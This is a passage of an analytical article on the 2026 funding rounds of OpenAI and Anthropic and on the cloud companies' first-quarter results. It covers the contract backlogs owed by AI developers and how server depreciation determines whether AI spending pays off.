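Existing OpenAI shares change hands only occasionally and in private, so later funding rounds give a clearer view of what investors thought. Anthropic raised $65 billion on 28 May at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, passing OpenAI for the first time. It was still cheaper relative to its sales:

| Company and date | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Multiple |
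|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | $24 billion | 35.5 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 (IPO) | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |
| OpenAI, December 2026 (sought) | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |

The $68 billion is Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. Counting revenue roughly as OpenAI does would raise the IPO multiple to 24, close to the multiple OpenAI was asking for. But Anthropic's revenue was growing, so the $68 billion probably understates its annual pace by November, which would make the true multiple lower.

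Despite the Journal's article, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion in September, after its strong summer, at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, 64% more than in March. PitchBook scores AI companies out of ten for the quality of their business. Rolfes wrote in a note on 28 April that OpenAI's score of 4.2 looked likely to fall to the high threes, but in June it was 4.8.

In October, OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking to $1.25 trillion and then cut the amount it planned to raise to $20 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Funding Target Cut By $10 Billion As AI Slumps*, citing the Financial Times. Some investors had reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares. By early November, OpenAI had secured $11 billion, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln* (2026). Investors from the United Arab Emirates were to lead the round,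 and a later offer to wealthy individuals was meant to raise the rest.

That $11 billion is close to the $12 billion that OpenAI raised in the spring from everyone except Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Most of the groups expected to take part in the autumn were investment firms, which don't sell chips or cloud services. Such investors may therefore have been nearly as willing to invest as they were in the spring, and the spring round may have looked so successful largely because suppliers and SoftBank provided nine-tenths of the money. The comparison is rough, because Microsoft was among the smaller investors in the spring and SoftBank also planned to join the autumn round.

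Anthropic's IPO made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion first expected, and was trading at about $1.4 trillion by 1 December. Investors could now buy shares in OpenAI's strongest competitor and sell them on any trading day. They could also compare the two companies' losses. Including pay in shares, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, or $1.35 for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic lost $567 million, or about three cents per dollar. Some investors told the Financial Times that the two valuations should not be so close.

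Rolfes had warned of this in an April note, arguing that the first AI developer to list would set the standard by which investors judged the others. Rolfes also predicted in the note that OpenAI's IPO would slip from the end of 2026 to the middle or end of 2027. OpenAI filed for an IPO in June, still hoping to list that year, but later moved its plan to the first half of 2027. Rolfes was right about the delay and the order. It is harder to say how much the order cost OpenAI, because AI shares were also falling and Anthropic, too, had to accept less than it wanted.

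At the start of December, OpenAI had still not closed the round and had given investors more time to join. Some of them thought it might have to list at less than $1.25 trillion, according to Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار*. The $1.25 trillion OpenAI was asking was 47% above the March valuation, so the spring investors would have lost money only if that price fell by about a third.

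OpenAI also planned to borrow, but it had no rating from the main credit agencies, which would probably make its debt expensive. The Paypers reported that the agencies were expected to give Anthropic a high junk rating, just below the level that cautious lenders require, after its IPO. OpenAI had far larger losses, so it could not count on a better rating. However, it already held more cash than it expected to burn in 2027.

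## What the large technology companies' results showed that week

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon reported results on the evening of 29 April, two days after the Journal's article. All four spend heavily on chips and data centres, so investors expected to learn whether spending on AI was continuing and whether customers were paying for AI. Share indexes were close to record highs, so prices could fall a long way if the results disappointed.

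### The fear of an AI bubble

People who feared an AI bubble thought AI share prices and data-centre spending had grown beyond what AI revenue could justify. Most of Nvidia's sales come from other companies' capital expenditure, the money they spend on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. Those companies can keep buying only if their own customers eventually pay enough for AI. OpenAI was one of the largest such customers, so if its revenue was behind plan, some of the new data centres might never pay for themselves.

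In a Bloomberg article republished by NDTV Profit, Amanda Lyons, head of research at Energy Group Capital, said the four companies had "a narrow path". Any hint of lower spending would look bad for all their suppliers, while a sharp increase would raise doubts about returns. She was probably right about the mood, but it also meant that a worried investor could treat almost any figure as a reason to worry.

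Analysts raised the same worry with Microsoft (2026) on its earnings call. Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley asked "who's paying for all this", because his bank's survey of technology chiefs did not show overall technology budgets growing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered that the money would come from lower costs or higher revenue at the businesses that use AI agents. One of his examples was the bank HSBC, which used agents to cut the time taken to resolve customers' problems by more than 30%. That is a real benefit, but it gives little indication of how much HSBC would pay for it.

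Mark Moerdler of Bernstein said investors were nervous because Microsoft's capital expenditure was growing faster than its revenue. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, replied that most of the spending went on equipment that starts earning quickly, and that the company had over $600 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. She did not say in that answer how much of the $600 billion OpenAI had promised to pay.

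### What the four companies reported

| Company | Growth in cloud revenue | Contracted future sales | Capital expenditure, January to March | Plan for 2026 | First reported share move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 63% | $462 billion | $35.7 billion | $180 billion to $190 billion | +6% after hours |
| Microsoft | 40% (Azure) | $627 billion | $31.9 billion | About $190 billion | About −2% after hours |
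| Amazon | 28% | $364 billion | $44.2 billion | No figure in its release | Down the next morning |
| Meta | Sells no cloud services | — | $19.8 billion | $125 billion to $145 billion | Down after hours |

The company figures come from Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Microsoft's call, and the releases of Amazon (2026) and Meta (2026). The exception is Amazon's contracted sales, which Cloud Wars reported. Growth rates compare the quarter with the same quarter in 2025. Capital expenditure is not exactly comparable across the companies because Microsoft and Meta include some leases.

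The four companies together spent about $132 billion in three months, roughly 12 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together earned in the same period. Much of the equipment serves Google's search engine, Meta's advertising and ordinary cloud customers, so the comparison exaggerates how extreme the spending was. Meta's revenue, nearly all of it from advertising, grew by 33%.

Two of the three companies that gave plans for the year said higher component prices had pushed up their spending. Meta raised its range by $10 billion, mainly for this reason. Microsoft said higher prices accounted for about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion. Alphabet raised its plan by $5 billion only to include investment related to Intersect, which it had bought in March. The higher plans therefore contained less new capacity than the headlines suggested, although the extra money was still income for component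 makers.

Microsoft expected to spend a little over $40 billion between April and June, which left nearly $120 billion of its planned spending for the second half of the year. That is almost $60 billion a quarter, nearly twice what it spent between January and March. Alphabet said its capital expenditure would "significantly increase" again in 2027.

The share moves give only a rough idea of how investors took the news, because trading is thin outside regular market hours. Alphabet's shares rose 6% (Kaohoon International, *Alphabet's 1Q26 Revenue Surges as Cloud and AI Lead Growth*, 2026), while Microsoft's slipped about 2% (PYMNTS, *AI Is Fueling Microsoft's Growth. Can It Sustain the Costs?*). Meta's shares also fell (Huamani, *Meta beats revenue expectations, boosts capital spending forecast for 2026*, 2026), and Amazon's were down the next morning (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

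Lyons's narrow path partly explains how the shares moved. Alphabet and Meta both raised their spending plans, but payments from Alphabet's outside customers were growing by 63%, while Meta had no such customers. Microsoft fits this explanation less well, because its shares slipped even though Azure had grown by 40%.

### How much of the contracted sales came from OpenAI and Anthropic

Backlog, also called remaining performance obligations, is the value of what customers have contracted to buy but the supplier has not yet delivered. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), investors use it to estimate future revenue, and companies use it to plan and justify their capital expenditure. The combined backlog of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle rose from more than $1.6 trillion in February to $2 trillion by the end of April.

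Microsoft had disclosed a quarter earlier that OpenAI accounted for 45% of its backlog, then $625 billion, or about $281 billion. In April there was no talk of OpenAI's share, as Directions on Microsoft (2026) noted. But Microsoft did say that its backlog had grown by 99% in a year with OpenAI and by 26% without it, which is enough to work out a minimum. The backlog a year earlier must have been:

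$627 billion ÷ 1.99 = $315 billion

If none of that came from OpenAI, the other customers' contracts had grown to:

$315 billion × 1.26 = $397 billion

The remaining $230 billion, or 37% of the total, must then have been OpenAI's. If OpenAI already had contracts with Microsoft a year earlier, its share in April was higher than 37%. Either way, about three-quarters of the year's growth came from OpenAI. New orders from everyone else grew by 7%.

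| Supplier | Contracted sales | Largest known AI customer | Estimated amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $627 billion | OpenAI | $230 billion to $281 billion | 37% to 45% |
| Oracle | $553 billion | OpenAI | About $300 billion | About 54% |
| Alphabet | $462 billion | Anthropic | Up to $200 billion | Up to 43% |
| Amazon | $364 billion | OpenAI | Up to $138 billion | Up to 38% |

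Oracle's total comes from Cloud Wars and predates the April results. The estimate of OpenAI's share assumes that Oracle had delivered very little of its $300 billion contract by then. This is likely, since the large payments were not due to start until 2027.

Amazon's share is less certain. OpenAI's two contracts with Amazon were worth $138 billion, a little of which OpenAI had already used. Cloud Wars reports that Amazon's backlog grew 49%. If that was over one quarter, like its figure for Google, the backlog rose by about $120 billion in the same three months that OpenAI agreed to spend an extra $100 billion. Anthropic had also agreed to rent up to five gigawatts of Amazon's chips, but Amazon did not state the value of that deal in its release.

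A week after the results, The Information reported that Anthropic had agreed to spend $200 billion with Google over five years, according to Reuters' *Anthropic commits to spending $200 billion on Google's cloud and chips* (2026). Google's backlog had nearly doubled in one quarter, rising by roughly $223 billion to $462 billion, so Anthropic could account for about nine-tenths of the increase. Alphabet had attributed the increase to demand for its business AI products and to sales of its own AI chips, without naming a customer. However, the two companies signed a deal in April, after the quarter had ended, so the backlog may not have included some of the $200 billion.

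These estimates add up to between 43% and 46% of the $2 trillion. The Information put the two developers' share at more than half, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bets Big on Google Cloud with $200 Bn Deal*. That is plausible because the table omits what Anthropic owed Amazon and Microsoft, and another $85 billion to $135 billion would bring the total to half.

A backlog like this is poor evidence that demand for AI will justify the spending. OpenAI may have promised more than it can pay, and counting those promises in Microsoft's and Oracle's totals does not make payment more likely. The suppliers also build data centres based on these contracts, so if OpenAI's forecasts are wrong, theirs will be too. Some of the money also comes from the suppliers themselves, as Amazon had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google was reportedly putting up to $40 billion into Anthropic.

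Microsoft expected to deliver only about a quarter of its contract backlog within a year. That part had grown by 39%, while the part due later had grown by 138%. Most of the increase was therefore in payments due from OpenAI and others from 2027 onwards, the period that worried Friar.

Revenue already earned is better evidence. Google's cloud business, Amazon's cloud business and the Microsoft division that includes Azure together brought in about $24 billion more revenue than in the same quarter of 2025. OpenAI's total costs for the quarter, including staff, were about $12.7 billion, and it was already spending heavily a year earlier, so its extra spending can explain less than half of the increase, and probably much less. Anthropic's spending would explain some more, but it is hard to attribute all the growth to two customers. Google also said its cloud customers were using 45% more than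 they had first committed to, which suggests many had committed to less than they wanted.

### What the results meant for OpenAI

OpenAI's claim that computing power was scarce looked stronger after 29 April. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said that its "Cloud revenue would have been higher if we were able to meet the demand". Microsoft expected to be short of capacity until at least the end of 2026. Both companies wanted to justify large budgets, but neither had a missed target to explain, so their statements are more credible than OpenAI's. They suggest a shortage across the industry, but that would not explain OpenAI's losses to Anthropic.

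The results also gave some new evidence that customers were moving to rivals. Paying monthly users of Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for businesses, grew by 40% in a quarter. On Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications, the number of customers who had used both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models doubled in the same period. That fits the pattern in Ramp's payment data.

Developers' use of Google's models, though, was not obviously growing faster than their use of OpenAI's. Google's own models were processing more than 16 billion tokens a minute through its API, up about 60% from 10 billion a quarter earlier. OpenAI's API had gone from 6 billion tokens a minute in October to 15 billion in March, or about 73% growth a quarter. Developers pay very different prices for different models, so these figures compare use rather than revenue. Still, they make it hard to argue that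 Google was causing OpenAI's developer business to shrink.

The results gave the least evidence about whether OpenAI had promised more than it could pay. Money that customers pay Google for Gemini doesn't help OpenAI pay Oracle, and OpenAI may have been counting on some of those customers. Strong demand improved Oracle's chances of finding another customer for its computing capacity, but Oracle's contract with OpenAI ran for five years, and nobody on the April calls promised that the capacity shortage would last that long.

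Cloud growth then sped up. Amazon (2026) reported that its cloud revenue grew by 37% in the second quarter, and Pichai (2026) reported 82% growth for Google's in the *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Google's cloud revenue rose by 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, according to AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings*, though that included sales of AI chip systems that customers ran in their own data centres. Microsoft's backlog reached $677 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*.

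OpenAI's revenue also grew quickly that summer, then stopped growing in October, right after Google's cloud business had its best quarter of the year. Cloud growth would have been a very poor forecast of OpenAI's sales.

### Why higher revenue does not show that the spending pays

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip instead of subtracting the full price from that quarter's profit. This yearly charge is called depreciation. Whether the purchase earns a return depends heavily on how long the chip stays useful, which nobody knows when revenue first comes in.

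Suppose a cloud company spends $30 billion on servers. Customers pay $9 billion a year to use them, and electricity and staff cost $2 billion a year, so the servers bring in $7 billion a year in cash. (These are round numbers chosen for illustration.)

| Years the servers last | Depreciation per year | Profit per year | Cash received minus purchase price | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $10 billion | −$3 billion | −$9 billion | Negative |
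| 5 | $6 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion | About 5% |
| 6 | $5 billion | $2 billion | $12 billion | About 11% |

Revenue in the first year is $9 billion in every row. If the company assumes the servers will last six years, it reports a profit from the start. If newer chips make them worthless after three years, it has lost $9 billion, and it will have to write off the half of the purchase price it has not yet charged against profit. Falling prices would have a similar effect, because revenue would shrink while the cost of the servers stayed the same.

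Depreciation also lags behind spending when a company is building quickly. Microsoft (2026) recorded $10.2 billion of depreciation and similar charges in the quarter, up from $7.7 billion a year earlier, but paid $30.9 billion for new property and equipment. Amazon recorded $18.9 billion of these charges and $44.2 billion of purchases, while Meta recorded $6.0 billion and $19.0 billion. Together, the charges the three companies deducted from profit equaled 37% of their purchases.

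Microsoft's 2026 plan gives an idea of what comes later. Hood said that about two-thirds of the quarter's capital expenditure went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, and the rest on assets that should earn money for 15 years or more. If the same split applies to the whole $190 billion, and the short-lived equipment lasts five years, the yearly depreciation on one year's purchases is:

($127 billion ÷ 5) + ($63 billion ÷ 15) = $30 billion

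Microsoft's charges were running at about $41 billion a year, so one year's purchases would raise them by nearly three-quarters, not counting old equipment that drops out of the accounts. Its revenue was growing by about $51 billion a year, which would cover the increase, but the added revenue also has to pay for electricity, staff and the costs of everything else Microsoft sells.

Cloud profit margins had mostly held up. Google Cloud's operating margin, which counts depreciation as an expense, rose to 32.9% from 17.8% a year earlier. Amazon's cloud margin slipped from about 39% to 38%. Microsoft's gross margin on cloud services fell to 66%, and the company expected 64% in the next quarter. These margins are a serious objection to the claim that AI was already losing money for the cloud companies. But they don't show what margins will be once the 2026 purchases are fully in the accounts,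 and Alphabet warned that depreciation would keep weighing on profit.

Net profit was a worse guide than usual to how the companies' businesses were doing that quarter, because it included large gains on investments in private companies. These gains came from investors valuing the private companies more highly, not from customers' payments. Amazon's net profit of $30.3 billion included a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its investment in Anthropic. Alphabet recorded $37.7 billion of other income, mostly from such gains, which was almost as much as its operating profit of $39.7 billion.

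The strain was clearer in the companies' cash flow. Amazon's 12-month free cash flow fell from $25.9 billion to $1.2 billion, mainly because of AI investment, and it raised $53.4 billion of long-term debt in the first quarter. Alphabet still had $10.1 billion of free cash flow in the quarter and $126.8 billion in cash and securities, but in June it announced a sale of new shares that it expected to raise about $85 billion (Alphabet, 2026).
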